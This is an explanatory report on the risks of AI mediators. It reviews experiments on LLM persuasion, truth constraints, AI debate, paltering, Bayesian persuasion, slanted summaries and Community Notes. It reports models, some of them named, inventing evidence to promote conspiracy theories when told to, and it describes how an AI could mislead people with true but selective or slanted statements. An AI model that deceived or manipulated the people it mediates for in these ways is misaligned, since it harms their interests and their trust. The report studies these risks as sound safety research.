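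The team also gave the model one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, 27% more than the 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

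The number of facts seems to explain much of this. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything the team tried. (Shorter replies didn't weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs, so a few well-chosen facts may sometimes do as well as many.)

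Talking to the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, so the message alone had about two thirds of the effect. That is roughly consistent with the 79% for conspiracy beliefs. A mediator that can post evidence but not discuss it would therefore have somewhat less influence, but it would correct fewer errors. More than a third of the shift from conversation remained a month later.

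The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a second model rated 62% of them accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were rated accurate. A participant in the first group would have heard nine or ten doubtful claims instead of about two.

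But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its persuasiveness didn't rise. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims went up by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, inaccurate claims also didn't add to persuasiveness once the team accounted for the total number of claims. Errors may become more common when a model has to produce many facts quickly. If so, a truth constraint would make a mediator more honest without making it much less persuasive.

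Newer models respond differently to the instruction. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording in experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, telling models to supply facts was no more persuasive overall than simply telling them to persuade. The instruction to supply facts made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 but weakened GPT-4.1 considerably, cutting the shift in opinion from 17 percentage points to 13, which is still a large effect. Telling a model to rely on facts may raise or lower its influence, so a designer would have to test the particular model.

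### When nobody gives the AI a side

A mediator's operator might have no position and tell the AI to have none. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. One version of the AI was told to hold that it had gone too far, another that it had not gone far enough, and a third had no assigned position. None was told to persuade.

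Both opinionated versions moved people towards their positions, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. The version without a position also moved people in the pro-feminist direction. GPT-4o presumably leaned that way by default, which would also explain why it argued that side more effectively. A mediator can therefore steer people even if neither its operator nor its instructions favour an outcome.

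But people may shift in the same direction when they learn more from any source, so a shift alone doesn't prove bias. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly identical amounts. Both also moved towards progressive views by similar amounts, so the chatbots' own leanings may have added little to the shift.

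In a second trial, with 1,711 people, a chatbot instructed to persuade had no more effect on beliefs than an ordinary one. This seems to contradict the much larger political experiments. One possible reason is that participants had their own questions to research, which left the model less control over the conversation. Another is that the model argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts towards and away from the truth could have cancelled out in the average.

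Search results are a modest standard for a mediator, since they can be slanted too. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed a more demanding standard, the Deliberative Poll, for which Stanford designed its discussion platform. They argue that an AI's influence is more likely to be legitimate if it moves people in the same direction as this process does. The standard doesn't require anyone to agree in advance on which direction is right.

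In one study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models or, as a control, talked to one about travel. The models' role was to discuss rather than persuade. Four earlier Deliberative Polls had covered the same 65 proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with the AI. The conversations about travel produced no such pattern.

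This is fairly reassuring about the direction of the models' influence, but it can't rule out a shared slant. Experts choose the briefing materials for the polls, and the models learned from a lot of expert writing, so both could lean the same way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no process is free of bias, and caution that an AI might produce the same shift by a different route, or a better-informed shift in the opposite direction.

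The AI compares less favourably on agreement, which matters more to a mediator. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with the AI, it didn't narrow. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered people's existing views, but didn't test this.

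It may also matter that participants talked to the AI alone. The Habermas Machine also worked with group members separately, but it gave them a common text to respond to, and their views converged. A mediator that briefs each side privately may leave both better informed but no closer to a deal.

Participants' impressions of an AI are a poor guide to how much it changes their views. They rated some of the six models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, yet the models changed their views by similar amounts. In the feminism experiment, the AI's flattery affected how people experienced the conversation but was not linked to how much their opinions changed. An operator who relied on satisfaction surveys to detect steering would probably miss it.

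### Evidence for both sides

A different safeguard is to give each side its own AI system to argue for it. Most experiments with this approach come from research on AI safety, where the aim is to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. These experiments measure whether people reach the right answer, not whether opponents reach agreement.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the participant could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half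 the time.

With two AIs, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The second average hides a large difference, which comes out if we split the sessions by whether the single AI was arguing for the truth:

| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs, one on each side | 63% | 70% |
| One AI, for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
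| One AI, for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

A single AI adviser corrects more errors than a debate between two when it argues for the right answer. But when it argued against people who had started with the right answer, about half of them gave up that answer, even though the adviser cited real research. On these figures, a single adviser would do better than a debate only if it argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time.

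That helps reconcile the debate results with those on conspiracy beliefs. A good model will nearly always take the right side on whether the moon landings happened, and adding an opponent would probably just help people keep the false belief. 70% is much harder to reach for a mediator in a contested dispute, especially if its operator has an interest in the result. Often there is also no right answer, only a division of money that both sides can accept.

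The exact threshold is not very reliable, because it comes from one subject and a small group of people. The second AI also helped some people more than others. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a single adviser, but among sceptics the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), offers some support. It used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are partly guessing will drift back towards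 50% on a second try. The two groups ended only nine points apart, so the advantage of debate was probably smaller than the 16-point gain suggests.

A single chatbot that presents both sides is closer to a neutral mediator than a pair of advocates is. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that gave an argument for the user's view and one against it in each reply. In the study, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. They talked with this balanced chatbot, one that always disagreed with them, or one that always agreed. Of those who used the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their stated position, compared with 59% for the opposing chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one.

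The agreeing chatbot gave people no reason to change their minds, so the one-third who did probably had unsettled opinions to begin with. Compared with that baseline, the balanced chatbot may have had almost no influence. People also trusted it more than the one that always disagreed, which would help a mediator. The study was small, used an old model (GPT-3.5), and didn't require the chatbot to cite evidence.

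When the evidence is lopsided, a mediator that gives both sides equal space makes the weaker side look stronger than it is. Suppose that courts nearly always award the full amount in disputes like the one over the unpaid bill. Presenting one favourable ruling for each side would then encourage the client to hold out for a very unlikely result. Reporting how often courts rule each way would be fairer, but it would no longer look balanced to the client.

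Somebody also has to decide what the AIs can cite. In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers supplied the reference sources for both sides. If a company that runs a mediation service assembled the library of past cases, its choice of cases could favour suppliers over clients before either AI wrote anything.

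## True statements that mislead by selection or framing

A library of past cases can favour suppliers even if every case in it is accurate, so a mediator that quotes from it can mislead without lying. A truth constraint, a rule that allows an AI to make only accurate claims, would not prevent this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection such a rule does give by having an AI argue for conspiracy theories with and without it.

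### What the truth constraint removed

The four experiments worked much like those in *Just the Facts*, except that the 3,996 American participants were unsure about the theories they described. The team kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and told the AI to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. A second AI with web access checked the models' claims.

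| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing for: rise in belief | Arguing against: false claims | Arguing against: fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but a single instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half, while debunking stayed about as effective. A typical conversation had around 12 checkable claims, so false claims in an argument for a theory fell from about three to less than one.

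The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the constrained model had orders to promote a theory, it didn't do so. Often it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was less persuasive, keeping 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these account for the result, since

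0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3,

which is close to the 4.6 that the team measured. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's changing sides, but on these figures the weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of it.

The 64% is the more worrying number for designers of mediators. A model that said almost nothing false still moved people considerably toward conclusions that were nearly always false. It could do this by stressing suspicious facts, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. Even without the rule, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation, so it is a little puzzling that the rule weakened the model's arguments at all. Perhaps the rule also made the model's tone more cautious, but the experiment didn't test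 this.

The third experiment used different participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, and its prompt both added the demand for accuracy and removed the permission to invent evidence. These differences make the size of the drop less certain.

Conspiracy theories are also a favourable test for a truth constraint. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a model that must be accurate has little it can say in support of them. In the dispute over the supplier's unpaid bill, each side has plenty of facts in its favour. The supplier did some of the work well and some late or not at all, and a mediator that wanted a high settlement could talk at length about the work done well. It would probably keep more than 64% of its influence under a truth constraint.

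The fourth experiment gave four leading models from different developers permission to invent evidence, and relied on whatever safeguards they already had.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

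GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can therefore build into a model something like a truth constraint that an operator can't simply delete from the prompt. But given how the other three models behaved, no one can assume that a model has such a constraint. Developers have since replaced all four models. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half of Grok's, and Claude changed people's views at least as much.

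GPT-5.2 also needed information that the theories were false to resist. It would not have that kind of information in a private dispute, so it might follow an instruction to favour the supplier without detecting anything wrong.

### Paltering

Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, a mediator might tell the client that the supplier has won every case it brought over an unpaid bill, without mentioning that it brought only one. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways AI systems deceive, calls this pragmatic distortion and distinguishes it from fabrication and from omission, where the system merely fails to provide something relevant.

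Human negotiators palter too. In *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and they asked whether it planned to use this land commercially. The firm did plan to, and some buyers said so, while others lied or paltered by replying that they had only developed residential property before.

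| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering worked about as well as lying. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer equally until they learned the buyer's real plans, and then rated buyers who had paltered about as dishonest as those who had lied.

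A second experiment, with 98 pairs negotiating online, suggests that paltering can also prevent agreements. When the researchers told buyers to palter, 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% when they told buyers to be honest. Those percentages represent only seven failures and one, so the true difference could be much smaller. Buyers who paltered and got a deal made about $1.6 million more, on paper, but when failed negotiations are included, buyers who paltered did no better than honest ones. A mediator whose operator wants as many settlements as possible might therefore have some reason to avoid paltering, though it would have less reason if the operator wants a particular kind of settlement.

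Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. About half said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright. Of the same executives, 32% considered their palters honest and 5% considered their lies honest. These figures need some caution because Harvard later concluded, after investigating other papers, that co-author Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project in which Gino's co-authors record who collected which data, three of the other four say Gino helped collect the data for this survey but not for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

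If the survey is roughly right, many people consider paltering a kind of honesty. An operator could therefore tell a mediator to be truthful, watch it palter, and sincerely believe it was following the rule.

Paltering is also hard to detect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI judges labelled the tactics that human and AI persuaders used to lead people to a wrong answer. The judges agreed less about misleading but true statements than about any other tactic, with a score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet these statements seemed to matter, because persuaders' odds of success were 58% higher in conversations that contained them, after controlling for the other tactics.

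In that study, persuaders who were free to lie rarely misled with true statements alone, doing so in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. An auditor who looked only for false claims would have found at least one in nearly every conversation that contained a true but misleading statement. A mediator constrained to tell the truth misleads people less, but the misleading it still does is harder to catch because no false claims accompany it.

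### Designing the inquiry

Even under a stricter rule that requires the mediator to report everything it finds, including evidence against the side it prefers, the mediator can still steer a listener by choosing what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can work even when the listener is perfectly rational.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to get each case right. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both know this. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full result of the investigation truthfully, but chooses whom to question and which tests to run. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

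| Investigation | Guilty people it incriminates | Innocent people it incriminates | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30 |
| Prosecutor's best design | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 60 |

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor's best design always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then

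(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. The judge sends 60 people to prison while knowing that half of them are innocent, because in each single case conviction is as good a guess as acquittal.

This investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. The judge would have been right in 70 of the 100 cases by acquitting everyone, and is right in the same number by relying on the prosecutor's evidence (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent ones acquitted). With a perfect investigation, the judge would have been right in all 100.

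A higher standard of proof limits how many innocent defendants the prosecutor can get convicted. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/t of all defendants convicted, for any t above 0.3. A judge who requires 90% certainty convicts at most a third of defendants, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

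The prosecutor's strategy works only because the judge has a cut-off for convicting. Evidence can't shift a rational person's beliefs in one direction on average, since whatever makes some cases look stronger must make others look weaker. The prosecutor gains by bringing 60 cases just up to the cut-off and letting the other 40 fall to zero. He loses nothing on those 40, because the judge would have acquitted those people anyway. If a client instead offered to pay the supplier in exact proportion to the chance of losing in court, no choice of inquiry would raise the average payment. But parties usually accept or reject a settlement as a whole, so they have a cut-off too.

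An AI mediator with a legal database is in much the same position as the prosecutor. It can search for rulings that awarded a supplier most of an unpaid bill. It will find some whether or not the supplier in this dispute has a strong case, and it can report every result in full. Publishing the search terms would help people who don't realise how easily such a search succeeds. It wouldn't be enough on its own, since the judge in the example knows all about the investigation and still convicts 60 people. A right to order a different search would protect a client better.

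The theory describes what an ideal persuader could do by choosing what information to reveal, and language models seem to be getting better at this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested models on tasks based on the theory and found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained substantially more than weaker ones.

### When silence gives the sender away

A skeptical listener can sometimes keep a speaker from misleading by selection. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a person who can hide evidence but not falsify it may have to reveal everything if the listener assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

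Suppose an inspector has scored the supplier's work from one to five, with each score equally likely. The client can't see the report unless the supplier shows it. If the client assumed that hidden reports averaged three, suppliers with a four or a five would show theirs. The remaining hidden scores would be one, two and three, which average two, so suppliers with a three would show theirs too. Hidden reports would then average 1.5, so suppliers with a two would show theirs. This process, which economists call unraveling, would leave only suppliers with a one hiding their reports, so the client could infer that any hidden report had a score of one.

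No rule against selective evidence would be needed if, in practice, clients could ask the mediator for rulings on both sides and correctly infer that anything missing would hurt the side the mediator favours.

But the client has to know that the report exists. Suppose that inspectors visit only half of all jobs, at random, and that a supplier can't prove that no inspection took place. Silence may now be innocent. If suppliers hide scores of one and two and show the rest, a client who hears nothing should expect an average quality of

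(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 2.6,

where 0.5 is the chance that there was no inspection and each 0.1 is the chance of one particular score. Suppliers with a one or a two do better by staying silent, since the client takes them for a 2.6, and suppliers with a three do better by speaking up. So the process stops there. The worst suppliers hide among the ones who never had an inspection, and those pay for it, because the client rates them below their true average of three.

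The client knows even less about what an AI mediator may have left out. A language model has learned from more documents than anyone could list, and a legal database may hold thousands of relevant rulings or none. When the mediator mentions no ruling in the client's favour, the client can't tell whether it found none, didn't look, or left one out.

The client also has to know which way the mediator leans. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested source may be enough if the listener reasons strategically and is well informed about the issues and the source's preferences. A client who doesn't know that the operator prefers high settlements can't tell which omissions to suspect.

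People tend not to be suspicious enough of missing information, even when they know why someone might withhold it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal a number or stay silent, and receivers had to guess it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A divorcing couple has no chance to learn from such feedback, though a company that goes to mediation every month might.

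### Summaries that change the tone

Mediators usually summarise evidence, and a summary can change how the evidence sounds even if it keeps all the facts.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a fairly small effect by the usual conventions, but readers of opposite summaries would end up about half a standard deviation apart.

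Summaries that stressed harms also lowered people's support for related policies and their intention to act, while summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Attitudes changed more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. A mediator's summary also usually comes first, and there may be no other results below it.

Xu and colleagues wrote slanted summaries on purpose. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested how often models slant summaries without being told to. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in about 22% of cases.

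That overstates the danger somewhat, because most changes were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative happened in less than 1% of the news summaries and in 1.6% to 4% of the reviews. Some changes must also be classifier errors, since many texts are close to the line between two labels. And the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3, so current ones probably do better.

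The changes also went in both directions. In the news interviews, every model turned some neutral texts negative and a slightly larger number of negative texts neutral. A mediator that did this would sometimes make the supplier's complaint milder than it was and sometimes harsher, which would be bad for mutual understanding but wouldn't consistently favour anyone.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how a goal changes a mediator's summary of evidence. They wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave each one three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the six facts twice. The first prompt asked for a neutral summary to support the decision. The second gave the model a role in an institution and described the institution's goal, such as gaining more customers. It included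 no instruction to mislead anyone or leave anything out.

The models hardly ever dropped a fact because of the goal. The largest change was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts shifted by about one fact in every 11 summaries. In GPT-5.4 it didn't shift. But all twelve models put favourable facts earlier. Among pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points.

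The wording changed most. A judge model scored how the summary presented each fact, giving 1 for a slant towards the institution's goal, 0 for neutral and −1 for a slant away from it. The average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30, which is equivalent to the goal adding a favourable slant to 15 to 30 of every 100 otherwise neutral facts. Describing a fee as "just $8,900" would count as such a slant, but a fact-checker would have nothing to object to because the summary gives the correct number.

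Giannouris and colleagues did not show the summaries to readers, so the study did not measure how much these changes would sway anyone. The study also made omission easy to avoid, because a model that has six facts can mention them all. A model that has 600 rulings must leave most of them out, and a goal might affect its choice much more.

### Checking the sources

Requiring the mediator to cite its sources works only if the sources support its claims and somebody reads them, and neither is certain.

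In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues checked whether the pages that models cited when answering medical questions supported the models' statements. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited source did not support about 30% of individual statements. Newer models may do better, but the finding at least shows that a citation alone doesn't prove a statement.

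Few readers would notice misleading selection or framing. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits. People in a dispute have far more reason to check sources than someone doing an ordinary web search, and their lawyers have even more. But most of the disputes that AI mediation would newly reach don't involve lawyers.

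Better citations and more careful readers would solve only part of the problem. A mediator could accurately cite court records for the claim that the supplier has won every case it ever brought, and a reader who followed the link would find a judgment in the supplier's favour. In Bowling Green, anyone could check the summary for omissions against the full published data, but few disputes have such a data set.

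### Checking for omissions

For a mediator, the nearest equivalent to that full data set is a list of facts that both sides agree are relevant. Software could then check that anything the mediator writes about the case includes every fact on the list.

The *JANUS* results suggest that models would usually pass such a check and slant the text in other ways, so the check would need to cover more than omissions. Order is the easiest to fix, since the software can shuffle the facts or alternate between the two sides. For wording, the mediator could quote the agreed list word for word, which is dull to read but prevents it from adding slanted words such as "just".

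An auditor could also use the method of *JANUS*, by giving the same model the same facts without the operator's instructions and comparing the two texts. This would expose an instruction that favours suppliers, but not a slant the model has by default, because both texts would share it.

Some attempts to correct tone automatically could make matters worse. One of the 18 remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried makes the model less likely to choose negative words. They found that targeted remedies can work, but in a mediation this one would tone down a justified complaint along with an exaggerated one. Another of their methods, which seems safer, divides a long document into three parts and gives each an equal share of the summary, so that the beginning doesn't get too much space. A mediator could likewise give the two sides' statements equal shares of a summary.

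None of these checks can find a fact that isn't on the list. Asking for totals would catch some misleading true statements, since "the supplier has won its only case" doesn't sound very impressive. But someone has to decide which rulings from other disputes are similar enough to count, and the percentage in the supplier's favour may depend heavily on that decision.

### Letting each side add evidence

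The people a missing fact would help are usually best placed to notice that it is missing. So a mediator could show everything to both sides and let each add documents, rulings or a reply before anyone decides.

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, summarising work by Milgrom and Roberts, write that this is enough if, whatever the truth is, at least one of the sources wants it known. A dispute over money fits this condition fairly well, because the client wants it known if the work was poor and the supplier wants it known if the work was good.

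The condition can still fail. If only the supplier has records of who was on site and when, the client can't supply the truth, even though it wants the truth known. Both sides may also prefer to hide something, such as cash payments that neither declared for tax. That may not harm either side, but it can harm others with a stake in the agreement, such as the children in a custody case.

Milgrom and Roberts also warn that competition between interested parties is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or ill informed, although it can be if their interests are opposed strongly enough. In a mediation, the parties themselves decide. A client may dismiss a relevant ruling only because the supplier found it, just as people value a proposal less when it comes from an opponent. The mediator could verify the ruling and vouch for it, but would then be judging the evidence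 again.

Rebuttals can be very effective when people listen to them. At the end of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had talked to an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in the conversation. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory dropped by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started.

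That is a best case for a reply, because the second AI could see the whole conversation, including the first one's instructions, and had false claims to point to. To answer a mediator that misleads with true statements, the client would need to know what was missing, and the supplier would never see what the mediator had said in a private caucus. A rule that lets each side add evidence therefore also needs a rule that the mediator show both sides the same thing. Letting each side add evidence also favours whoever has more time, money or skill to search for it. An AI assistant for each party could narrow that gap, as long as the mediator's operator doesn't supply both assistants.

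## Community Notes, where opposing sides decide which evidence is shown

Besides letting each side add evidence, a designer could let people from both sides decide which evidence appears. Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, works roughly this way. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a source, under posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X, then called Twitter, began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

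Community Notes annotates posts rather than mediating disputes, so nobody negotiates or has to reach an agreement. It is still relevant to AI mediators because a note's writer, now often an AI, can't decide whether the public sees the note. A mediator under a cited-evidence rule could work the same way, with people from both sides approving each piece of evidence before the parties see it.

### The scoring rule

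In a simple vote, the larger side could approve whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that Twitter used instead. It predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n are viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. Their product is positive if rater and note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The software finds the values that best predict all the ratings together, without any data on the raters' politics. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint scores.

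Only i_n determines whether a note is displayed. The software penalises large values of the first three terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so shared viewpoint accounts for as much of the ratings as possible before i_n rises. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its i_n was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed hidden with the label "needs more ratings".

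Suppose that the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and raters have a viewpoint score of either +1 or −1. Ninety people from the first side and ten from the second rate two notes:

| Note | First side: helpful | Second side: helpful | Overall | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 81 of 90 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 82% | 0.2 |
| Shared | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80% | 0.5 |

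To fit the one-sided note, the software needs 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 for the first side and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 for the second. That gives a viewpoint score of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. The shared note has slightly fewer supporters, but viewpoint explains none of its support, and X displays it. (The penalties would change these numbers a little.)

Polis's consensus score serves the same purpose, but Polis first has to sort people into groups. Community Notes places people on a continuous scale, so it doesn't have to decide where to draw the boundaries. In 2022 that scale had a single dimension, because adding a second barely improved the predictions. It would therefore have given little protection to a minority that differed from everyone else over something unrelated to the main political divide.

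Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this kind of scoring with an older rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the older rule. The team was using this survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect, and in a later survey the chosen method's effect was 26%. More people also found the new method's notes helpful, with an increase of about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Requiring support from both sides seems to select evidence that the more sceptical side will accept, though it is uncertain how much more persuasive this evidence is than what a plain supermajority would choose.

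### Effects on sharing, and the delay

People share a post less once it has a note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46.1% after the note appeared. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method on a larger set of posts and found a 61.2% fall. The effect was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers. People were also more likely to delete their own posts after a note appeared.

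But much of the spreading happens before the note arrives. Notes reduced a post's total reposts, including those made before the note, by only 11.6% in the first study and 14.9% in the second. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

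Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X plans to notify people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a note. This would only partly remedy the delay, because the alerts could correct people's beliefs but wouldn't undo their reposts. Delay matters less in mediation, where the parties can usually wait a day for evidence before they sign.

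Most proposed notes never appear. In the 2023 data, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Poynter (2024) found that fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. Some claims with millions of views received no notes at all. Top-rated notes addressed questions such as whether French has a word for "toes".

Many of these notes fail because too few people rate them. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, and in 2026 data, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than that. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. Some of those were probably bad, and others were probably accurate notes that one side didn't like.

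### AI writers and human raters

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems write notes alongside people while only people rate them. The group, which included three members of X's Community Notes team, argues that trust in a note depends on who judges it rather than who drafts it. They also suggest training the AI writers on the ratings. A second model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, estimate the note's score, i_n, from those predictions, and reward the writer when that estimate is high.

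In a similar small-scale experiment called Supernotes, conducted earlier, software drafted many syntheses of the notes that people had proposed for the same post. A model trained on past ratings then picked the one most likely to appeal to a wide range of people. Recruited participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three quarters of the time. The experiment took place outside X, so it didn't test whether X's own raters would approve of such notes.

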